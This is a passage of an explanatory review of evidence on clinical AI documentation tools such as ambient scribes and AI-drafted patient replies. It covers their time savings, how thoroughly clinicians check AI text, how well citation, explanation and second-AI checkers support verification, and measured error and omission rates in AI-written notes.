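UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes another randomised trial, with 66 physicians and other practitioners. According to Consultant360, the scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Less exhausted clinicians might check more carefully, but exhaustion scores don't measure how carefully they checked.

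Non-randomised comparisons also mostly find small savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter. Non-users' time in the same organisation fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe may account for only about 12 seconds of the saving.

Emergency departments report larger savings during the shift. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors spent about 73 fewer seconds documenting each encounter when they used an AI scribe, after adjustment for differences between patients. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a study of more than 198,000 emergency encounters in which AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes a note and human scribes saved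 3.3. The AI scribes also produced longer notes, which take longer to read.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 clinicians in another emergency network wrote with and without AI. Median active editing time was about the same, at 19.2 and 18.4 minutes, but clinicians finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier because they started on them sooner. This could help with checking, because a doctor who reviews a note three hours earlier has had less time to forget the visit.

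AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have saved even less time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply, and sent longer messages. They may have spent some of the extra reading time checking the drafts, but they also had more text to read. In the pilot by Garcia and colleagues, reading and writing times did not change, although clinicians reported a lighter task load. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed editing and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

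The clinicians' relief may still be real, since editing a draft can be less tiring than writing one from scratch. But a hospital that expects the tool to free time for careful checking will often gain only a minute or two per note.

### What does it mean to check 70% of AI text?

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff how much they check instead of timing them. The survey ran from January to March 2026 at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania. They invited 315 people and analysed 126 responses from physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly reported checking 70.3% of its text on average.

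Most of them were not using scribes. About nine in ten used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. Clinicians can often check these documents against the patient's record. A scribe's note could be harder to check because the conversation it is based on has ended, so the 70% figure may not apply to scribes.

The questionnaire asked clinicians what percentage of the AI-generated text they used they would "check line by line against the source information" before entering it into the record. By this high standard, a clinician who read every letter carefully but never opened the chart should have answered 0%. Stoiacovici and colleagues report the result as a share of outputs, but the question asked about a share of text. A clinician who fully checked seven letters in ten and one who checked 70% of every letter could both have answered 70%.

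Clinicians who trusted AI more reported checking less. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. But the two measures overlap, because two of the five items on the trust scale asked whether AI output needs word-by-word checking and whether the respondent would trust an AI-drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through. People who think checking is unnecessary would score as more trusting and would also be expected to check less. Even without the overlap, the survey could not show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who rarely check come to trust the tool because they see few of its mistakes.

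By contrast, the 36 of 56 regular users who had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care reported checking more of the text than those who had never found one (74% compared with 64%). An alarming mistake may have made them more careful, or they may have found mistakes because they were already checking more.

The average doesn't show whether residents are checking selectively or have become complacent. One resident might compare every dose and test result with the chart but skim the greeting and the standard advice about follow-up. Another might check the first seven letters of the afternoon properly and sign the last three unread. Both would answer 70%, but the second resident's patients would be at much greater risk. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge both interpretations. They also point out that text nobody checked line by line may still have been edited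 before it entered the record.

To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would need to know which passages clinicians skipped and how many errors those passages contained. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend independent review of the documents to see whether people who say they check more leave fewer errors. Clinicians may overstate how much they check, because few would want to admit to a researcher that they had filed something unread. These users also estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, but we cannot tell from the survey how much of that time they saved by skipping checks.

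### Fast output and fast work

A tool's designers choose how fast it produces output, but managers usually decide how many patients are on the list. A hospital could buy a scribe that drafts a note in 30 seconds and still leave its doctors five minutes between appointments to check it, or it could use the same scribe to justify removing those five minutes.

There is a financial reason to use the time an AI scribe saves to see more patients. In a commentary for Contemporary Pediatrics (2025), a paediatrician estimated that a scribe should pay for itself if the clinician sees one or two extra patients a month. So far, the measured increase in visits is small. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, including 1,809 who adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time (*Implementing Artificial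 Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*), a 10% reduction (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*). The increase in visits was 0.49 a week (*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*).

A clinician with five eight-hour days of appointments who saves 16 minutes a day saves 80 minutes a week, and half an extra visit would take up perhaps ten of those minutes. On average, then, clinics do not seem to have filled most of the saved time with patients. Some clinics may have, and the study cannot show whether clinicians spent any of the remaining time checking notes.

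A fast draft can make checking easier. One comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues found that scribes produced a first draft about a minute after a 15-minute encounter. The doctor still remembers the conversation then and, if the patient is still in the room, can ask whether it was the left knee or the right. Doctors would lose this advantage if the scribe delivered its drafts in a batch at the end of the day. But doctors may also approve an instant draft right away. If they see a fluent, finished note before they have had time to think about the visit, they may find it harder to notice what is missing.

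A maker can slow approval by delaying either the draft or the signature. Delaying the draft would give the doctor time to jot down the main points first, as in a read-first workflow, and that list would help reveal omissions. The Swedish scribe uses the second kind of delay, so clinicians cannot transfer a note to the medical record until a mandatory review period has passed. Sanmark and colleagues did not compare notes with and without this period, so its effect on errors is unknown. The wait gives doctors time to read the note, but they can spend it on something else.

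Faas and colleagues found that graders in a hurry were frustrated, but this does not by itself show how much extra time would have helped. To test this for an AI scribe, researchers could plant errors in its notes and randomly assign clinicians to wait zero, 30 or 100 seconds before signing. A longer wait might also raise the false alarm rate, since clinicians with extra time might change sentences that were already right.

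A hospital can also work out in advance how much time a hold would take. For a doctor who would otherwise sign at once, a 30-second hold on each of 24 notes a day would take 12 of the 16 minutes that Rotenstein and colleagues measured. A 100-second hold, long enough to read the 400-word note once, would take 40 minutes. A doctor who already spends that long reading each note would lose no time.

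## Does the output show what a clinician needs in order to check it?

Making clinicians wait before they sign helps only if they have something to check the output against. A tool can provide links, citations, a confidence score, a highlighted image or a written explanation with its output. Some of these allow much more checking than others.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. One example is an AI used to determine whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to accept the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI would not allow this check.

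Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of AI explanations to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either one alone. By their classification, the explanation allowed verification in only five tests, and the pair did better in all five. In 21 others, including one on sepsis treatment, it allowed no verification and the pair did no better. In the remaining three, the pair did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

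This split is less convincing because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Their argument also concerns individual decisions, and they accept that explanations may help developers debug a model. Still, it suggests a useful question to ask about any feature: what does it let the clinician check that they could not check before?

### Links to the transcript or chart

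A link from a sentence in a note to the transcript passage behind it comes closest to giving clinicians what they need to check the note. A doctor who doubts a dose can click the link and read what the patient said, without searching the transcript.

The doctor still has to compare the meaning of the note with that of the linked transcript passage. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two of three commercial scribes wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations by turning the patient's history into examination findings. Suppose a patient says on the phone that their ankle is swollen, and the note records swelling on examination. A link would take the doctor to a sentence about a swollen ankle, and a hurried doctor might accept the finding. A link also can't reveal an error in the transcript. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the note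 and transcript will match, and only the recording will show the mistake.

How a tool creates its links also matters. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* compares three methods for answering questions from hospital notes: adding citations while writing the answer, adding them afterwards, and writing only from passages chosen beforehand. A citation added afterwards may point to a passage that resembles the sentence but played no part in producing it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study of one model by van Dort and Heuss, who found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

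### Citations to the medical literature

Decision support tools often cite papers or guidelines. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A list of references often shows only that the sources exist.

SourceCheckup, an automated method developed largely at Stanford, tests whether the sources a language model cites support what it says. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* and found that 50% to 90% of models' answers contained something their cited sources did not support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement.

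An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. After each tested model answered, GPT-4 split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every cited source. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average.

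The type of question made a large difference. For GPT-4 with web search, the sources fully supported close to 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of answers to the more open-ended Reddit questions. A clinician's question about a complicated patient may be more like the Reddit questions.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on a stricter task. The models answered 222 synthetic questions from four heart disease and diabetes guidelines, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim so that a clinician could check the answer without opening the guideline. Most models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but the best models fully supported only 72% to 78% of theirs. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported 37.1% of them.

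Most of the failures were partial. For example, one answer said that a pregnant woman should hear about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. A clinician who saw most of the sentence confirmed might not notice that the timing was unsupported.

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. When a second model searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Telling the models to support every point of a sentence also helped most of them, though some claims still lacked full support. The test favoured the models because the guidelines were known to contain the answers. It also didn't check whether the guidelines were up to date, so a fully supported claim could still be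 wrong.

Without a quotation, the clinician has to find the source and read it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that checking a reference given only by author and year takes two to five minutes. An answer with six such references would take 12 to 30 minutes to check, which few clinicians have between patients. Citations to some types of source are also harder to verify. In one GPT-5.0 condition of *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of citations to journal articles could be fully verified, compared with 36% of citations to books.

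### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help a clinician decide which outputs to check first. For this to work, the scores have to be calibrated, meaning they match how often the tool is right. If a calibrated tool gives 100 findings a confidence of 80%, about 80 will be correct. The score doesn't show which findings are wrong, so the clinician still needs the scan or the chart to check them.

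Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, point out that neural networks often produce overconfident predictions. They also distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. The patient's data may be ambiguous, in which case another test might help, or the model may have been trained on too few similar patients, in which case the clinician should probably give its answer little weight. A clinician can't tell from a single percentage which reason applies.

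Bakumenko and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. A score such as "92% confident" could mislead them into agreeing with the output without checking it, because the score contains no evidence about the patient.

### Heatmaps and written explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model. If the model reports a bleed on a CT scan, the heatmap shows the radiologist where to look to check it. It helps much less with a diagnosis such as heart failure, where a coloured region shows what the model used but not whether the diagnosis is right.

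Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

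Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

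This result is worse for explanations than Fok and Weld's argument implies. They allow that, at best, an explanation may expose reasoning so plainly wrong that a person can disregard the answer. These explanations exposed such reasoning, and clinicians still did worse. Some may not have recognised what the highlighting meant, while others may have recognised it but still been influenced by the prediction.

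Later research has tried explanations that clinicians can explore. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians working with and without a tool that predicts a patient's risk. The tool plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it and lets the clinician open the measurements for each factor. With the tool, clinicians reported a lower workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians questioned the data more and took slightly longer.

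Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. But more confidence with similar accuracy is worrying, because a more confident clinician may be less inclined to check the output again. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which lists of influential features added to users' mental load without helping them detect errors.

Written explanations can fail in the same way. The FDA recommends that makers of some decision support software explain the basis of the software's advice in plain language, but a clear explanation can still contain nothing the reader can check. A doctor learns very little from "The model considered age, blood pressure and kidney function." If the explanation is "Creatinine rose from 90 to 160 since Monday," the doctor can look up the creatinine results and see whether it is true.

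### One answer or several, and how much text

A tool can also give a ranked list of possibilities instead of a single answer. For a breathless patient, a list containing pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung might prompt the doctor to look for findings that distinguish them. If the tool gives only one diagnosis, the doctor may consider only whether it seems plausible.

A ranked list can still leave out the right diagnosis. Conformal prediction, one of the techniques Bakumenko and colleagues recommend, limits how often this happens by producing a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 95%, about one set in 20 would miss it, and when the model is uncertain, the set might be too long to be useful. There seems to be little trial evidence on whether clinicians catch more errors with a list than with a single answer.

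Length affects how long a check takes and what the clinician has to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that quotations were less likely to support longer claims in full, so a tool could make checking easier by putting one claim in each sentence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), experts rated the medical tool OpenEvidence above three general models for verifiability and source quality, including in a separate analysis of answer length. These ratings measure how easy the answers looked to check, not how many errors the experts caught.

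A shorter note is quicker to read, but the tool has to leave more out. Some omissions are fine, since a good note doesn't record everything said in a consultation, but the clinician has to notice the ones that matter.

### Omissions leave nothing to click on

Links, citations and highlights attach to something on the screen, so they cannot show that a scribe left out a penicillin allergy. The note would be dangerous even if every link led to a passage that fully supported the linked statement.

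Fok and Weld's maze has the same limitation. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. To rule out an exit, a person has to search the whole maze, much as a doctor looking for omissions has to go back through the consultation.

Language models have similar difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. They were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. Marking each gap recovered much of the loss, but nobody can mark the gaps in a real note without already knowing what is missing.

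### Can a second AI do the checking?

A product can have a second model read the transcript and the note and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, tests how well such checkers work.

The researchers needed notes with known errors. All 98 clinicians' notes that they audited from two public collections differed materially from the transcripts, so they could not treat clinicians' notes as correct. They used a model to list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and repaired the note to match it. They then introduced one error into a copy of each repaired note. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The consultations were simulated or scripted.

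The researchers tested eight versions of a checker, which differed in whether the model also looked for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the checker rated the faulty note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing at random would score about 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the versions showed the same gap with a model from another company.

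Paired discrimination overstates how well a checker would perform in a hospital, where there is no clean copy to compare with. On single notes, the two versions of the checker that looked for omissions and gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes. Rewording the instructions, asking repeatedly and using software to improve the prompt did not make detection good enough to use.

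Breaking up the task worked better than asking whether anything was missing. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. The researchers tested one version that does this in separate steps and another that does it in a single prompt with more computing time for reasoning.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What a flag contains |
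|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original versions | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| List and check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

For omissions that the researchers graded critical, detection rose to 39.7% with separate steps and 58.9% with the single prompt. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in paired discrimination, and the rest came from making the model give a separate verdict on each fact. Both list-and-check versions have a d-prime of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note.

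Both still miss most omissions. Suppose 20 of 100 notes lack something important. The version with separate steps would flag about five of these and two of the other 80. Of the 93 unflagged notes, 15 (about 16%) would still have an omission. The single prompt would reduce this to about 14%. A doctor who assumed an unflagged note was complete would be wrong almost as often as before.

Omissions were especially hard to catch when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 omissions where a scribe left a finding out of the examination section but included it in the plan, the version with separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions may do less harm, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

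The researchers also ran the checkers on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The checker with separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the others. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier audit missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. A hospital therefore can't assume that a checker's published error rates will hold for its own notes.

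The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed the multi-step checker they recommend. The physician who validated samples of the work was also an author. However, the company's own production checker scored only 0.518 on omissions, and the researchers released the benchmark, prompts and judgements for others to test.

A maker that offers a second AI as the check should therefore separately report how well that AI detects omissions, since a good overall score may come mostly from detecting added or altered content. The multi-step checker's overall score had the reverse problem. It measures how many listed facts the note covers, and inventing a finding doesn't remove any real ones, so it was poor at detecting added or altered content (0.66). A product that uses this method also needs a checker for such content.

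The clinician's workload also depends on what a flag contains. With only a low score, the doctor has to compare the whole note with the transcript, which would take almost nine minutes of reading in the earlier example of a 15-minute consultation. The doctor has just one fact to check if the flag shows that the clindamycin allergy is missing and quotes the patient mentioning it.

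## How many errors in AI-written notes and messages do clinicians miss?

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the errors in a tool's drafts, the errors that remain after a clinician reviews them, and the harm those remaining errors do to patients. Researchers have often counted errors in drafts. They have measured the errors that remain after review much less often, mostly in small simulations, and studies of harm usually rely on doctors' estimates of how much damage an error could do. If one AI draft in three contains an error, a clinic's signed notes could still be almost perfect, or they could contain every error in the drafts because its doctors sign without reading.

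### What is there to catch?

*One note in three*, the August 2026 census of scribe errors, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations included UK primary care recordings with actors as patients, US outpatient encounters and scenarios written by the researchers. An AI model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these candidates against the note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618 candidates, including many repeats of the same mistake, in 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

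Some of these errors might be rarer in a clinic, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Scribes also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date based on the day the researchers ran the recording. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still contain at least one error.

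Several of the remaining errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. This might lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved the dose of paracetamol. A third recorded an ECG as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it.

Two of the scribes also produced the invented telephone examinations mentioned earlier. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note contained an examination section describing the rash. The researchers found such notes for ten consultations but could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. The clinician who made the call should be able to spot this error, but a colleague who reads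 the record later has no reason to doubt the examination.

### Why counts of errors differ so much

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the models were. One of the models rejudged 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a lenient instruction to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of candidates it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

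The choice of model mattered too. Under the strict instruction, the other company's model found errors in 54.8% of the same notes.

Clinicians' judgements did not settle which standard is right. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 published errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict count leaves out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible problem. *One note in three* also cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on which flagged errors were genuine.

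The standard would also affect any estimate of how many errors clinicians miss. The full panel upheld 134 errors in the 115 notes, while the lenient review upheld 1,023, including all 134. If doctors reviewing these notes corrected 100 errors, all among the 134, they would have caught 75% of the errors by the strict standard and 10% by the lenient one.

Audits differ most in the share of errors that are omissions. In the scribe audit by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The same team categorised the errors from both, so the products probably account for some of the difference. *One note in three* reports a share of 23.1%, but cites 76.3% across five platforms (Anderson and colleagues) and 86.3% for ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts (Kernberg and colleagues).

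The researchers attribute the low figure to how they counted, not to a lower rate of omissions in these scribes. A more lenient instruction would not have eliminated the difference, since omissions made up only 28.2% of the errors upheld under the lenient one. Omissions were also only 31.1% of the candidates in that sample before the models judged them, and people reading for what is missing might have proposed a different mix. Under the strict instruction, the models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement, whereas a reader can check a stated fact against the transcript. In 10 of 40 rejections that the researchers examined, the models rejected an omission because the fact appeared in another section of the note, where a doctor who looked only in the usual section would miss it.

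The gap nearly disappears when studies count errors the same way. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated. They also reported invented content in 11.5% of drafts and, in 9.3%, real information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or included by mistake.

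### How do notes written by clinicians compare?

A hospital also needs to know whether AI drafts contain more errors than the notes they replace. The census can't show this because it included no clinician-written notes. It cites a comparison by Palm and colleagues, who worked for a scribe vendor, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. If those figures are roughly right, invented content would still appear about two-thirds as often if physicians wrote the notes themselves.

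HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a comparison by Reddy and colleagues in the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes for five standardised primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the AI notes lower than the human notes. The raters used a modified version of a common note-quality scale. Scores on the original scale can be unreliable. In an earlier study of emergency notes, two ratings of the same note correlated at only 0.07.

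The difference was smaller for discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital. Reviewers who did not know which version was which scored the two about equally for correctness but found the AI versions less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

Clinicians leave things out as well. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems staff discussed aloud never reached the record. They also cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented material. An AI scribe may therefore change the kind of error in the record as well as the number, so clinicians used to looking for gaps in their own notes would have to start looking for events that never happened.

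### What do reviewers catch?

*One note in three* did not test whether clinicians would catch the errors before signing, but describes such a test as the obvious next step. Studies of other clinical documents give some idea of what that test might find.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced left it in.

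Nobody planted this error, so it is a fair example of what the tool does. But a detection rate of five in six for one error is weak evidence about other errors, and even for this one the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. The physicians had also written a note for the same patient shortly before, which probably made the invented splint easier to notice.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians had included the missing items when they wrote by hand, and in 21 of 36 notes they had not. The researchers infer that the items were not very important. These physicians might also be poor at catching the omissions, since someone who did not think to write an item down is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The researchers report how many physicians removed the invention but not how many restored the omissions.

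Editing made the drafts more concise, but there is no sign that it made them more complete or accurate on average. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each note they edited. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38), and scored the handwritten notes lowest on both. The differences between drafts and edited notes disappeared when the researchers counted only the first time a rater saw each case.

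In a randomised trial in Kyoto, by contrast, doctors' editing clearly improved AI drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 eye doctors to produce a discharge summary and a referral for each of six simulated patient records. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the unedited AI drafts lowest. In most areas of quality, they rated the edited drafts above the documents that doctors wrote alone.

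The tools may explain much of the difference. Song and colleagues trained their model on real discharge notes from the hospital, so its drafts may have needed little correction. The Kyoto tool used a small general-purpose model, chosen for speed, to fill in templates. Review can improve a worse draft more, even if the reviewers are no more careful. A doctor who fixes ten of 20 errors in one draft improves it more than a doctor who fixes the only error in another, despite catching a smaller share of the errors. Quality scores don't measure that share, so the Kyoto trial shows that editing helps but not how many errors the doctors missed.

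The clearest detection rates come from the two studies of radiology reports mentioned earlier. In the study by Gertz and colleagues, which included spelling mistakes, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the planted errors, and *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports 80.0% for attending radiologists and residents. In the head CT study, where the errors were factual, readers caught 33% to 69%.

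These rates may not apply to AI scribes. A reader can often find a left-right confusion because one sentence of the report contradicts another. If a scribe records the same wrong dose throughout a note, nothing in the note contradicts it, so the clinician can find the mistake only by comparing the note with the conversation or their memory of it.

Human review worked comparatively well for notes produced by older dictation software. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to transcribe the wrong words, which often make no sense in context. The same reviewers might catch fewer errors from language models, whose sentences make sense even when they are wrong.

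Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, because they have to remember what the text left out, perhaps after seeing several more patients. Automated checkers are also poor at finding omissions, so a hospital can't rely on software to find the ones its clinicians miss.

### Do edits show that clinicians caught the errors?

Hospitals and vendors can count edits much more easily than missed errors. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. Some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while others rewrote 69.3% of the text.

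The physicians' ratings suggest that most of this editing had little to do with errors. They had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, far more than the 14.9% they left unedited. The two samples were different, but if both are typical, physicians edited at least half of all drafts despite having no concerns about them by the survey's standard. They may have been adjusting the style or adding a thought. An edited note is therefore poor evidence that someone checked its facts.

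AI-drafted messages raise the same problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that the drafts tended to be longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves, so some edits may simply have shortened them.

*Editing with AI* (2025) had doctors edit AI-written answers to patients' questions and describes automation bias as an emerging risk. As the answers became more standardised, the researchers saw a danger that doctors would adopt the AI's defaults as their own. Doctors might then make fewer edits even if the drafts were no better, because they would no longer have their own idea of what an answer should contain. This concern comes partly from group discussions with doctors and is not a measurement of how often they would miss an error.

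### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

The errors discussed so far are wrong or missing facts. A draft can also have the facts right but leave out the reason for a decision, which can take much more work to fix.

Atiku and colleagues studied newborn discharge and AI documentation. In four online discussions about the latter, health workers said that drafting was faster but that they still had to check sources and make corrections. A smaller number said they had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the AI text had left out.

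Some health workers describe the problem, but this qualitative evidence doesn't show how common it is or how often they fail to fix it. The accounts of reconstruction came from general discussions of AI documentation, and Atiku and colleagues infer that they also apply to newborn discharge.

Suppose a baby's discharge summary gives the correct weight, feeding plan and medicines but doesn't explain why the team kept the baby for three extra days. Perhaps a nurse saw the parents struggling with the feeding tube. The doctor signing the summary could check every number against the chart and find no mistake. To add the missing reason, the doctor would have to know it existed and then ask the nurse.

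AI can also give the wrong reason for a treatment change. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated primary care record. The AI's summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The full record showed the clinician raised the dose because the patient tolerated the first one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Someone who checked only the drug and the dose would have missed the error, and a later doctor might believe the patient's diabetes was getting worse.

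A reviewer who wasn't on the ward round may be less able to restore reasoning missing from the note. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. The doctors recognised that checking the notes would be a new job, though some thought it worthwhile. One suggested that a single intern could check and print the notes while the others dealt with urgent work. That intern could correct "axial dressing" to "aquacel dressing", one of the mistakes the doctors noticed. But an intern who had missed part of the round might not know that the surgeon had given a reason for delaying an operation, and the note would look complete without it.

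### How much harm do the errors do?

Most studies that mention harm rate the harm an error could cause if nobody corrected it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors in 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) at one of the top two harm levels, meaning a potentially serious or imminent risk. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The physicians rated drafts from their own visits, a median of about four hours later, so the figure excludes any serious errors they missed.

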